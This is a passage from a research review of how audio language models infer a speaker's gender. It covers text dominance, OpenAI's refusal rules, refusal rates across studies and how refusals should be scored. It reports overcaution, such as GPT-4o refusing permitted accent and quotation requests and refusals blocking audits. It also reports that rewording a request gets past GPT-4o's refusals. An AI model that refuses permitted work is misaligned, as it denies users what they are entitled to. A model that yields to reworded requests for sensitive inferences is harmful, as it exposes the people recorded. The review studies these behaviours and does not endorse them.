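| SALMONN | 72.8% | 7.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.1% | 47.8% | 32.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 66.4% | 8.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 52.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.9% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 32.8% | 19.4% | 22.0% |

These scores pool questions about gender, age and both together. Of the 72 sentences that contain an identity cue, only 20 concern gender alone. Age is harder to judge from a voice, and a question about both attributes is harder still, so the accuracy on gender could be much higher than the scores in the table. The pooled questions also have no single chance level, so the scores can't be adjusted for chance.

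Annotators who listened to a sample of the clips agreed perfectly on the speaker-identity questions and outperformed the models, so the voices were clear enough for people to do the task.

When the spoken words conflicted with the voice, three of the six models in the table answered correctly about two-thirds of the time or more. This fits the finding that Gemini, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini mostly followed the voice in the test by Liu and colleagues. Kimi-Audio's English answers were all correct, which is the clearest sign that an audio model can keep a speaker's voice separate from a stereotyped topic. However, "As a retired grandmother" is a stronger cue than any topic, because a listener who believed the speaker would have a good reason to give the wrong answer, whereas a job or hobby is weak evidence of gender.

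A false statement in the prompt lowered accuracy more than misleading spoken words did for SALMONN and Audio Flamingo 3, which both fell below 10%. Both models did better when the prompt and the spoken words were both misleading. A second false cue should not help, so the clips or the mix of questions probably differ between the conditions. Comparisons across the columns of the table are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models within a column.

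Xiong and colleagues base their main conclusions on a robustness score, which combines accuracy with a flawed measure of "acoustic sensitivity". The measure uses pairs of clips, one where the words match the voice and one where they conflict, and counts how often the judge's verdict of right or wrong differs between them. A model that ignores the voice gives the same answer to both clips, so it is right on the first, wrong on the second, and counted as fully sensitive. A model that always identifies the voice correctly is right on both, so it gets zero for sensitivity and therefore zero for robustness.

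When only the spoken words conflict with the voice, the published accuracy and sensitivity add up to exactly 100% for SALMONN, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, as they would if each model got every matching clip right. High sensitivity can't support the researchers' interpretation that models perceive the voice but trust the text, and plain accuracy is a better guide.

### Why text can outweigh sound

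Researchers use the term "text dominance" for a model's tendency to follow text when it conflicts with audio. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, measured it for spoken words, not speaker traits. He gave models a recording and a written transcript with one detail changed, such as "three cats" in place of "five cats". In the prompt, he warned them that the transcript might be wrong and told them to answer from what they heard.

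Across 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, GPT-4o 23.2%, Ultravox 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio 63.2%. Billa then replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, so that Gemini and GPT-4o had to choose between two texts. Gemini followed the false one only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. Both models can therefore obey the instruction when the evidence is text. Gemini also answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from audio alone, so poor hearing doesn't explain the gap.

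The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often Gemini followed the false transcript. In English and Japanese, it did so 19% of the time with the standard warning, 3.8% when the prompt called the transcript deliberately corrupted, and 33% when the prompt asked the model to transcribe the audio before answering. A gender test that asks for a transcript in the same reply could have a similar effect, though nobody has shown this for gender.

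Gemini, GPT-4o and Ultravox all did worse in Chinese than in English. Gemini, for example, followed the false text 31.8% of the time in Chinese and 8.1% in English. Kimi-Audio, which Billa did not test, made errors on conflicting topics only in Mandarin. The two findings may have different causes, because the misleading words in the gender test were part of the recording.

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They identified the components that matter most for answering from text and disabled them while the models handled conflicts like Billa's. On questions about a changed adjective, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 33% to 82% for Qwen2-Audio and from 37% to 92% for Ultravox. The spoken information must still have been in the models, because disabling those components could not have restored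 it if the text had erased it.

Without retraining the model, they also copied the audio's internal vectors from late in the network to earlier layers, which raised the average share of answers that followed the audio from 35% to 46%. These experiments tested which words someone said, but Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern for gender. A probe recovered the speaker's gender perfectly from Qwen2-Audio, while the model's answers followed a false claim in the prompt.

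### Changing the sound and keeping the words

The strongest evidence that models use the voice comes from altering it. Holtermann and colleagues divided their clips into eight groups by pitch. They then lowered the pitch of the highest group in equal steps, from its median of 219 Hz to 99 Hz, the median of the lowest group. They used 16 steps of about 7.5 Hz for open models and four steps of about 30 Hz for closed models.

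As the pitch fell, the share of "female" answers fell steadily across the models. The words, the speaker and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, so only the change in sound can explain the drop. Matched sentences show only that a model's answers correlate with the voice, while this test shows that changing the voice changes the answers.

The pitch-shifting software also introduced small artefacts, which altered the models' answers even when the shift was too small to hear. In the part of the study on stereotyped adjectives, processing alone seems to have raised Gemini Flash's share of female-coded choices for low-pitched voices from 25.2% to 34.2%. To allow for this, the researchers used clips with a negligible shift as their baseline. This removes the effect of running a clip through the software, but larger shifts may introduce larger artefacts.

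The method also lowers every frequency in the recording by the same proportion, so the resonances of the vocal tract (formants) fall along with the pitch. Lowering the pitch from 219 to 99 Hz multiplies each frequency by about 0.45. That would reduce the average formant spacing of the women in Cartei and colleagues' recordings to 534 Hz, which in the simple tube model corresponds to a vocal tract 33 centimetres long, nearly twice the male average. By the last step, the clips no longer resemble a normal man's voice. The fall in "female" answers could come from the lower pitch, the lower resonances or both.

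Other evidence suggests that pitch is only part of what models use. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. "I am tired" doesn't show the speaker's gender in English, but a Spanish translation has to use either *cansado* (masculine) or *cansada* (feminine). The part of these systems that predicts text is strongly biased towards masculine forms, and the study found that the sound of the voice can override this bias.

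They then traced which parts of the recording influenced the choice of gendered ending. The system that was more accurate on gender used first-person pronouns such as "I" to connect the gendered word with the speaker. Its cues were spread across the frequency spectrum rather than concentrated in pitch. Translation systems may work differently from general audio language models, but the result fits what is known about human listeners, who use resonances as well as pitch. Researchers could separate the two cues by lowering the pitch while leaving the resonances alone, then lowering the resonances while leaving the pitch alone.

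## Which models are meant to refuse, why, and do they?

An audio model may refuse to answer a question about a speaker's gender because its developer trained it to. OpenAI described such a rule for GPT-4o in 2024. Researchers who have since tested OpenAI's audio models report results ranging from refusing on every clip to answering on nearly every clip. Most other models hardly ever refuse.

### OpenAI's two categories

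OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a document about the model's risks and safeguards, divides guesses about a speaker into two categories. The first is ungrounded inference, defined as "inferences about a speaker that could not be determined solely from audio content". The examples are race, socioeconomic status or occupation, religious beliefs, personality traits, political attributes, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. GPT-4o is meant to refuse requests for these inferences, such as a question about how intelligent a speaker is.

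The second category, sensitive trait attribution, covers traits that the audio alone could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. GPT-4o should answer these questions but hedge, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

According to OpenAI, ungrounded inferences could lead to unfair treatment or reinforce stereotypes, while attributing sensitive traits could help surveillance or lead to worse service for people with certain voices.

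OpenAI taught GPT-4o both behaviours in post-training, the stage after the main training run that shapes how a model responds. In OpenAI's tests, an early version of the model responded correctly to 60% of the requests and the released version to 84%.

This single score makes it hard to tell how reliably GPT-4o refuses. A wrong response could be an answer to a question it should decline, a refusal of a question it should answer, or an answer without hedging. If the test were split evenly between requests to decline and requests to answer, GPT-4o could score 84% while correctly refusing anywhere from 68% to 100% of the requests it should decline.

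OpenAI did report the two kinds of error separately for a related rule, against identifying people by their voices. The released model correctly refused 98% of prohibited requests, up from 83%, and responded correctly to 83% of permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, up from 70%.

### Does the rule cover a speaker's gender?

OpenAI's list includes "gender identity", but not sex or the gender that listeners perceive. Listeners can't tell from a voice how people understand their own gender, so a question about identity fits the definition of ungrounded inference. But they can usually tell whether a voice sounds male or female, so a question about that fits the definition of sensitive trait attribution at least as well as that of ungrounded inference. If it is sensitive trait attribution, GPT-4o should give a hedged answer.

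He and colleagues interpret the rule more broadly. They write that gender inference is "explicitly prohibited by OpenAI's safety policies", and when they paraphrase the list they replace OpenAI's "gender identity" with "gender". "Explicitly" is too strong, but the model's behaviour supports their interpretation. They had 43 synthetic voices speak two sentences, one about a school dress code and one about rock climbing, and asked for the speaker's gender in three plain wordings. GPT-4o refused all 258 requests. It also refused every plain request to name a speaker's ethnicity.

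OpenAI may therefore have trained GPT-4o to refuse questions about whether a voice is male or female, or GPT-4o may have extended the rule to them from similar examples. The published definitions don't show which happened.

### What OpenAI has published since

Two OpenAI documents from 2026 neither repeat the rule nor withdraw it. One of them, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), announced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers. The announcement's safety section describes classifiers that can halt harmful conversations, a ban on using the models' outputs for spam or deception, and a requirement to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't mention inferring traits from a voice.

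*GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in July 2026. Testers tried to make the models identify speakers and their sensitive traits, but the card gives no results for either. It reports scores for eight other categories, including self-harm, hate and personal data. OpenAI doesn't say whether "personal data" includes a request to guess a speaker's gender.

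Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents whether the 2024 rule still applies. They also can't easily repeat OpenAI's tests, because, as He and colleagues complain, companies that test for these risks often keep the test material private. Many open-source developers don't test for the risks at all.

### How other companies' models behave

In the HearSay privacy benchmark, the nine models that the paper groups as open-source refused to state gender on 0.62% of clips on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused on between 0% and 1.55%. Gemini does decline other personal questions, however. The table compares its Flash version with GPT-4o Audio on all eight attributes that Wang and colleagues tested:

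| Attribute | OpenAI's 2024 rule | GPT-4o Audio refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | Refuse, if weight counts as appearance | 100% | 43.77% |
| Income | Refuse, as socioeconomic status | 94.17% | 61.12% |
| Education | Not named | 65.00% | 20.69% |
| Gender | Refuse for "gender identity" | 63.44% | 1.55% |
| Accent | Answer with hedging | 54.35% | 16.03% |
| Social stratum | Refuse, as socioeconomic status | 49.26% | 16.28% |
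| Age | Not named | 25.87% | 8.11% |
| Health | Not named | 20.16% | 13.17% |

Gender is the attribute that Gemini Flash refused least often. It behaves as though income were private and gender were not.

GPT-4o Audio only loosely follows OpenAI's distinction between traits the model should describe and traits it should refuse to describe. It refused more than half of the questions about accent, which is OpenAI's example of a trait to describe, but slightly fewer of those about social stratum, which it should refuse. The benchmark's prompt casts the model as a forensic voice profiler, which may have made it more likely to refuse ordinary questions.

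*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study by He and colleagues, shows a similar difference between companies when models are asked to identify 12 public figures from their voices. The researchers used prompts that GPT-4o mostly complied with, but it still refused on up to 16.1% of a speaker's clips, while Gemini 2.0 Flash refused on at most 2.8%. They suggest that Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio lack safety post-training for this task, which is plausible but inferred from the models' behavior.

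### Four studies of OpenAI's models

Four groups of researchers asked OpenAI's audio models directly for a speaker's gender:

| Study | Model, as the researchers name it | Recordings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43 synthetic voices, two sentences | Refused all 258 plain requests |
| Holtermann and colleagues | gpt-4o-audio-preview | 1,370 clips, mostly real speech | "Consistently declined"; no rate given |
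| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-Audio | Real speech, mostly lectures | Refused on 63.44% of clips |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-audio | 180 clips of six synthetic voices | Usable answer on 169 clips |

Liu and colleagues dropped the other 11 replies from their analysis without classifying them, so the refusal rate in their test was at most 6%. Chance can't explain refusal rates that range from 6% to 100%. The type of voice can't explain it either, since the highest and lowest rates both come from synthetic voices.

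**Model version.** The study by Liu and colleagues is the most recent of the four and found the fewest refusals, which would fit a decision by OpenAI to relax the rule. But it's unclear which version they tested, because they use "gpt-audio" and "GPT-4o-audio" for the same system. The wording of the request could also explain the difference. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o at first refused for all 43 voices, but it named the right gender for more than 90% of them after the request was reworded.

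**Wording.** That result shows that the prompt can determine whether a model refuses. Liu and colleagues asked whether the speaker *sounds* like a man or a woman, whereas the plainest prompt from He and colleagues asked whether the speaker *is* male or female. The first question concerns perceived gender, which OpenAI's definitions arguably allow the model to describe. But this distinction can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o Audio to judge by qualities such as pitch and timbre, and it still refused on most clips.

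Liu and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, while Wang and colleagues also asked for an explanation. A model that has to write a sentence or two has more room to explain why it won't answer. The rewording by He and colleagues changed both the context of the request and the answer format, so their experiment can't show which change mattered. To find out, researchers would have to change one at a time, using the same voices and the same dated version of the model.

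**Recognising refusals.** Differences in scoring could explain much of the gap between the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Holtermann and colleagues. In Wang's study, about a third of GPT-4o Audio's replies were neither refusals nor correct answers. If none of these replies named a gender, the model gave no answer on nearly 96% of clips, which Holtermann and colleagues could reasonably have described as consistently declining. They attribute the refusals they saw to an explicit safeguard.

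Scoring is unlikely to explain Liu and colleagues' result. They excluded replies that mentioned both genders, so a typical refusal, such as "I can't tell whether the speaker is male or female", wouldn't count as an answer.

Failed answers can be miscounted as refusals. When He and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to identify speakers, between 51% and 84% of its replies, depending on the person, contained no name, although it rarely refused outright. One reply was "This is a rhombus". Counting every reply without a name as a refusal would make the model appear to have a strong privacy safeguard, when it had failed at the task.

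### Telling a model not to infer personal attributes

Developers who use someone else's model can't easily retrain it, but they can add instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this on six models, none of them from OpenAI or Google, by adding a prompt that told the model not to infer personal attributes. They then asked the same questions as before. The table gives the average refusal rates:

| Attribute | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
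| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 27.76% | 99.93% |
| Education | 5.15% | 57.96% |
| Social stratum | 7.19% | 55.17% |
| Health | 15.03% | 43.73% |
| Weight | 17.09% | 37.68% |
| Age | 1.17% | 31.56% |
| Accent | 0.13% | 14.48% |
| Gender | 0.86% | 0.87% |

The instruction made the models refuse almost every question about income but had practically no effect on refusals about gender. The most striking case is Kimi-Audio, which refused on 97.96% of clips when asked for the speaker's age but on only 2.80% when asked for gender. MiniCPM-o refused to state gender less often with the instruction (1.00%) than without it (4.72%).

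Wang and colleagues conclude that physical attributes resist this kind of defence, but refusals rose considerably for age, weight and health, which suggests that the problem is narrower. They also suggest that MERaLiON can't follow safety instructions, but its refusal rate for income rose from 0% to 99.79%, so it could follow the instruction for that attribute. It never refused to state gender.

One plausible reason the general privacy instruction fails for gender is that these models don't count gender among the personal attributes it refers to. Gender recognition is a standard task in audio benchmarks, so developers have an incentive to train their models to identify a speaker's gender. A prompt that named gender explicitly might work better, but Wang and colleagues didn't report testing one.

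An experiment on emotions by He and colleagues suggests that models can also fail to follow specific instructions to refuse when the input is a recording. The researchers told three models to refuse any request to infer emotions in a workplace, and gave them a reply code to use for refusals. They then presented 174 clips of actors sounding happy or angry, in a scenario set in a law office, with a user pressing for an answer. GPT-4o refused on 43.1% of the clips, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio refused on none.

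When given transcripts instead of recordings, GPT-4o and Gemini refused every time and Qwen2-Audio refused half the time. GPT-4o and Gemini could therefore recognise a workplace and apply the rule. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sound, though, because the actors' sentences were emotionally neutral. The transcripts contained no emotion for the models to report, which made it easier to refuse.

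### Reasons to refuse

Misgendering is the most direct harm. Liu and colleagues asked models for speakers' gender to expose the models' errors, but they call the task "ethically problematic" because it assumes that gender is binary and that a signal such as a voice reveals it. They also note its history of harming transgender and non-binary people, citing two papers from 2018, *The Misgendering Machines* by Os Keyes and *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* by Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham.

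Greater accuracy wouldn't remove this harm, because neither "male" nor "female" is right for a non-binary speaker and a voice doesn't always match the speaker's identity. Liu and colleagues suggest letting models refuse or express uncertainty, and stopping them from volunteering a speaker's gender.

Privacy is a separate concern that applies even when the answer is right. People can't easily leave their gender out of their voice, as they can with a typed message. He and colleagues add that a user can switch off a camera but has to speak to talk to a voice assistant. The risk is greater when someone uploads a recording of another person, who may not know that a model is analysing it.

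A survey of 1,000 people in the United States by Holtermann and colleagues gives some evidence of what users want. They asked respondents whether they would be less willing to use voice input if they learned that a chatbot inferred attributes such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its responses. Overall, 43.6% said they would avoid such a system. The paper also reports that 32.7% would carry on regardless, but this figure appears in a sentence about daily chatbot users, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

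Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.78% expressed strong concern, compared with 8.29% of daily users. In a regression controlling for age, chatbot use and interest in voice input, men's odds of being more reluctant were about a third lower than women's. Younger people were more reluctant than older ones.

The survey is stronger evidence for telling users that models infer attributes from their voices than for refusing to state gender. Its question combined inferring attributes with adjusting responses to them, and a model that refuses to state a speaker's gender may still do both. The sample also provides little information about the people most at risk of being misgendered. Of the 540 respondents asked about gender identity, 98.9% reported one that matched their sex, which leaves about six people.

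### What the law covers

Privacy laws give companies a stronger reason to refuse to identify speakers than to refuse to state their gender, since the word "female" doesn't identify anyone. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, and the European Union's data protection law restricts biometric data used to identify a person. According to He and colleagues, it is unclear whether an audio model's internal vectors count as voiceprints. If they do, refusing to answer wouldn't be enough to comply with the Illinois law, which applies to collecting the data.

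The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. It also bans using AI to sort people by their biometric data to infer certain traits. A help page by OpenAI lists these traits as race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation.

Gender isn't on that list, so the ban on biometric categorisation doesn't by itself forbid a model from saying that a speaker sounds female. Other parts of the Act or other laws may restrict particular uses. OpenAI's list of ungrounded inferences overlaps with the Act's on race, politics, religion and sexuality, but also includes gender identity.

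Discrimination law is more relevant to gender, but it concerns how employers treat people. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by sex, so a company that screens job applicants with an audio model that favours men's voices could face a claim even if the model never mentions gender. The model's supplier might also be liable, since a federal court accepted in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) that a company selling hiring software could count as the employer's agent. These laws give companies a reason to stop models from using gender in decisions, but a model that refuses to name a speaker's gender can still use it.

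### Reasons to answer

Some tasks, such as translating "I am tired" into Spanish, require a choice of gender. Conti and colleagues found a masculine bias in translation systems, so a system that ignored the voice would misgender many women speaking about themselves. A summary that refers to the speaker as "he" or "she" raises the same problem, although an English summary can use "they" or "the speaker" instead.

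Accessibility is another reason, particularly for people who can't hear a recording. A deaf person reading a film's captions, for example, may want to know whether an off-screen speaker is a man or a woman, which hearing viewers can usually tell for themselves. The argument is weaker for people who struggle with text, including many older adults, people with disabilities and people with limited literacy. Voice input helps them, and in the survey by Holtermann and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them. But a voice assistant can do nearly everything people who struggle with text need without stating anyone's gender.

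Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse too much. Examples include GPT-4o Audio's refusals on accent and the permitted requests about famous quotations that GPT-4o got wrong in OpenAI's test. A rule meant to prevent harmful guesses doesn't help a language learner who asks about their own accent.

Refusals make models harder to audit. Holtermann and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o Audio out of their comparison of gender detection and bias. Liu and colleagues could measure the effect of topic on models' judgements directly only because the models answered. They recommend that audits include tasks that make a model commit to a gender. A company could keep the refusals for ordinary users and give auditors a version without them. OpenAI's policies already make an exception for good-faith safety testing, according to He and colleagues, but the model can still refuse to answer researchers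 who are allowed to ask.

### Withholding the voice instead

He and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on refusals alone, because simple changes of wording can defeat them. They propose the principle of least privilege, which computer security researchers have used since the 1970s and which says that each part of a system should have access only to what it needs for its job. A program for reading PDF files, for example, shouldn't have access to the microphone.

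Under this principle, developers of audio models should first ask whether the language model needs to hear the voice at all. An assistant that only carries out spoken commands could use a cascaded system. If the application does need sound, developers should limit which features the model receives. A pronunciation tutor needs to hear how a learner forms sounds and stresses words, but it doesn't need to know who the learner is.

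He et al. suggest disguising the voices in training data or removing sensitive features from recordings before the model processes them. They compare this with reports that software blurred faces in images before they reached GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model.

They also respond to two objections. The first is that training a model to refuse is simpler than redesigning the system around it. They accept that robust training could reduce the risks, but reply that current refusals are too easy to get around. The second is that models can infer private information from images too, so audio deserves no special treatment. They reply that speech is unusually easy to separate into parts, because a transcript keeps the words and drops the voice.

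This answer is convincing for cascaded systems, whose language model never receives the voice. But these systems lose emphasis and tone of voice, take longer to reply and pass on any transcription errors. Billa's comparison on emotion recognition suggests that the loss may be small for some tasks.

Filtering the sound is less certain to work. Pitch conveys emphasis and emotion as well as gender, so it is hard to remove the gender information without damaging the rest. Some of the anonymisation software that Rahman and colleagues tested and the retraining that Al Ali and colleagues tried left a good deal of gender information in place.

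Least privilege also doesn't settle what to do when a task needs the speaker's gender, as translation into Spanish often does. Users could choose the grammatical forms they want in a setting, so the translator wouldn't have to infer gender from the voice. The setting would work equally well for people whose voices lead listeners to misgender them. For recordings of other people, the system would still have to use neutral wording, offer both forms or guess.

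## How should refusals be counted in the score?

Suppose a test contains 1,000 clips, half of women and half of men. A model refuses to state the speaker's gender on 600 clips, names the right gender on 380 and the wrong one on 20. Depending on how researchers treat the 600 refusals, its accuracy is 38%, 68% or 95%, and its chance-adjusted score is −24, 36 or 90.

Studies of gender detection have used four rules for refusals, and exam marking supplies a fifth:

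| Rule | Who uses it | Result for this model | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the model out | Holtermann and colleagues | No score | Nothing about this model |
| Count refusals as wrong | Wang and colleagues | 38%, adjusted −24 | How often the model states the right gender |
| Drop refused clips | Liu and colleagues | 95%, adjusted 90, at 40% coverage | How reliable an answer is when the model gives one |
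| Use a third category | Xiong and colleagues | 38% right, 2% wrong, 60% refused | How often each outcome occurs |
| Give half credit | Exam markers | 68%, adjusted 36 | How the model would do if a coin toss replaced each refusal |

### What each rule assumes

Holtermann and colleagues left GPT-4o Audio out of their detection results because it consistently declined to answer. Excluding a model that almost never answers is sensible. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o refused all 258 plain requests, so its accuracy when answering was undefined (zero divided by zero).

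Excluding GPT-4o Audio also avoided a misleading result. Holtermann and colleagues were testing whether models that detect gender better are also more biased. GPT-4o Audio showed little bias in its choice of job titles, with a log odds ratio of 0.09 against 0.63 for Gemini Pro. Counting its refusals as wrong would have made it look like a poor detector with little bias, which would have supported the hypothesis without any evidence of what the model could detect. But exclusion needs a cut-off, and in the example, excluding the model would discard 400 informative answers.

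Wang and colleagues count every refusal as wrong. This suits their privacy benchmark, HearSay, because a model that refuses doesn't disclose the speaker's gender. In the example, 38% is the share of speakers whose gender the model correctly discloses. If the score is used to measure ability, however, this rule amounts to assuming that the model would have got all 600 refused clips wrong, when random guessing would get about half of them right.

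The rule can produce absurd results when refusals are common. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three two-way tasks that involved detecting fake audio. The model refused almost every time and scored 1.57%, 0% and 0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Correcting the first score for chance gives −97. The researchers acknowledge that such refusals make it hard to assess what the model can do.

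Wang and colleagues publish refusal rates as well as accuracy, so readers can partly undo the effect of refusals on the score. MiniCPM-o, for example, scored 89.67% overall and answered 95.28% of the clips. Its accuracy on the clips it answered was therefore 89.67/95.28, or 94.1%, which is close to the scores of most of the other open-source models.

Liu and colleagues dropped replies that mentioned both genders or neither. This assumes that the model would have done equally well on the dropped clips, but the assumption matters little when few clips are dropped. Even if all 11 of gpt-audio's dropped clips came from the 60 where topic and voice conflicted, its error rate on those 60 would be between about 73% and 92%, so it would still have misgendered most of these speakers. The results for GLM-4-Voice in Spanish are less certain because it gave a usable answer on only 41 of 60 clips.

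Putting refusals in a third category, separate from right and wrong answers, avoids assumptions about the refused clips. Xiong and colleagues sort replies into "correct", "trap" (the reply follows the misleading cue) and "other", which includes refusals. This helps only if researchers publish all three shares, because reporting accuracy alone, with "other" replies left in the total, is the same as counting refusals as wrong.

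Half credit treats each refusal as a coin toss. It applies the rule Lindquist proposed for blank exam answers to a question with two options. The model in the example gets 380 points for its right answers and 300 for its refusals, for a score of 68%.

### The net score and the bounds

Let r be the share of clips on which the model names no gender, and s its accuracy when answering. It is right on (1 − r)s of all clips and wrong on (1 − r)(1 − s). Subtracting the wrong share from the right share gives the net score:

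(1 − r)s − (1 − r)(1 − s) = (1 − r)(2s − 1)

In the example, r is 0.6 and s is 0.95, so the net score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36 on a scale where a perfect model gets 100. The formula multiplies coverage by the chance-adjusted accuracy when answering. If the model answers every clip, r is 0 and the formula becomes the usual 2a − 1. On a balanced test, a model that guesses whenever it answers gets 0 on average, however often it refuses.

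Adjusting the half-credit score for chance leads to the same number.

Very different models can get the same net score. A model that answers every clip and gets 68% right scores 36, and so does a model that answers only 36% of clips and gets them all right. The net score measures how much correct information a model provides per clip, so it depends on both the model's ability and how often it answers.

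To isolate ability, researchers would need to know how accurate the model would have been if it had answered every clip. Its existing answers only put limits on that figure. Its accuracy would be 38% if it had got all 600 refused clips wrong and 98% if it had got them all right. On the adjusted scale, these limits are −24 and 96, the net score (36) minus and plus the refusal rate (60). Counting refusals as wrong gives the lower limit.

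Testing more clips wouldn't bring these limits closer together, because the 60-point gap between them comes from the missing answers. With 400 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy when answering already extends only about two points either side of 95%.

The range of possible accuracy narrows if we assume the model would do at least as well as guessing on the clips it refused. Its accuracy on all clips would then be at least 68%, and its adjusted score at least 36, which makes the net score a cautious estimate of ability. This assumption isn't always safe, because gpt-audio did far worse than guessing when a speaker's topic conflicted with their voice. If refusals are unrelated to the voice or the difficulty of the clip, the best estimate of accuracy is 95%.

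### Nearly equal scores, different behaviour

Liao and colleagues give a real example from a task in which models decide whether two clips come from the same speaker. GPT-4o scored 14.49 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni scored 15.55, so they look equally bad. But GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions and answered the rest correctly. Qwen2.5-Omni also refused often, but made quite a few mistakes when it did answer. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o abstained deliberately, while Qwen2.5-Omni had trouble with the task itself.

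GPT-4o's net score would be 10.5, because it was right on 10.5% of the questions and never wrong. If it had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 10.5% to 100%.

On the paper's gender task, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 59.4 with English prompts, but the paper doesn't break this score down into refusals and mistakes. Suppose a model answers a share v of the clips of each gender and never makes a mistake. On a test with n women and n men, it labels vn clips female, all correctly, so its F1 for women is 2vn/(vn + n), or 2v/(1 + v). Its F1 for men is the same. A score of 59.4 would then mean that the model answered 42% of the clips. A model that answers every clip and gets 59.4% of each gender right would have the same score. This is only a rough illustration, because the published figure is an average over 16 collections, but it shows that 59.4 could come from a model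 that is very accurate when it answers or from one that is not much better than chance.

### GPT-4o Audio's 4.26% in HearSay

In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o Audio named the right gender on 4.26% of clips and refused on 63.44%. It was therefore right on 11.7% of the clips it didn't refuse (4.26/36.56). Guessing would score far higher, so many of its replies to those clips probably named no gender.

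This explanation is an inference, since the paper gives no breakdown, but the judge's instructions support it. The judge must decide whether the model refused on privacy or safety grounds and, if not, whether its answer matches the label. A reply that describes a clear, medium-pitched voice without naming a gender isn't a refusal and doesn't match the label, so it counts as wrong. The test prompt also encouraged such descriptions by asking the models to explain their reasoning from what they heard.

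If GPT-4o Audio did at least as well as guessing when it named a gender, it would have named the wrong one for at most 4.26% of clips. Its coverage, the share of clips for which it named a gender, would then be between 4.3% and 8.5%, and between 28% and 32% of all its replies would be non-committal. Its net score would be between 0 and about 4, whereas doubling its raw accuracy and subtracting 100 gives −91.

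The results for age show a similar pattern. GPT-4o Audio refused on 25.87% of clips and was right on 2.62%, so more than 70% of its replies were neither refusals nor correct answers. The nine open-source models were right on 30.51% of clips on average. Non-committal replies are a more plausible explanation for this gap than GPT-4o Audio being so much worse at estimating age. The GPT-4o Audio row may also describe a smaller model, because the paper's appendix lists "GPT-4o-mini-audio" instead.

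GPT-4o Audio's result distorts the comparison between open-source and closed models. The paper gives an average gender accuracy of 65.9% for the four closed models, 27 points below the open-source average of 92.9%. Without GPT-4o Audio, the other three average 86.5%, and the gap shrinks to about six points. Almost all of the closed models' 16.6% average refusal rate also comes from GPT-4o Audio, so that average is just as unrepresentative.

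### GPT-4o Audio's near-zero scores in DEAF

Xiong and colleagues report even lower scores for GPT-4o Audio on questions about a speaker's gender and age. Its accuracy was 0.9% when the spoken words contradicted the voice, 0% when the prompt contradicted it, and 3.4% when both did. They suggest that the model may behave as if it transcribes the speech and then reasons from the text. Such a model would score close to zero because it would follow the misleading text, but a model that refused to answer would also score close to zero.

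The researchers considered refusal as an explanation, but they checked it only for questions about emotion:

| Condition, emotion questions | Correct | Followed misleading text | Other, including refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt states the correct emotion | 93.6% | Not applicable | 6.4% |
| Spoken words contradict voice | 1.0% | 64.7% | 34.3% |
| Prompt contradicts voice | 2.9% | 94.8% | 2.4% |
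| Both contradict voice | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

The evidence is strong that GPT-4o Audio followed the text on emotion, especially when the prompt was misleading. This result may not carry over to gender, because OpenAI's list of inferences to refuse includes gender identity but not emotion. One of the benchmark's speaker questions asks directly for the speaker's "perceived gender", and GPT-4o has often refused such requests in other tests.

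Xiong and colleagues don't publish the share of "other" replies for the speaker questions, but we can estimate it from their sensitivity measure for the condition where only the spoken words mislead. For GPT-4o Audio, the judge's label changed between the matching and the conflicting clip in 35.8% of pairs.

A matching clip contains no misleading cue, so a reply to it shouldn't be labeled "trap". Every trap reply to a conflicting clip should therefore count as a change of label, which means at most 35.8% of the replies to conflicting clips were traps. Another 0.9% were correct, so at least 63.3% must have been "other".

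Some of these may not have been refusals. If a young voice talks about retirement and the model says the speaker sounds middle-aged, the reply matches neither the voice nor the cue. But when a question concerns only gender, an answer of "male" or "female" always matches either the voice or the cue, so "other" means the model gave no clear answer.

Reliance on transcription therefore can't explain most of GPT-4o Audio's replies in this condition. The model also can't have refused every time, because both clips in each pair would then have the same label and its sensitivity would be zero.

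### Recognising a refusal

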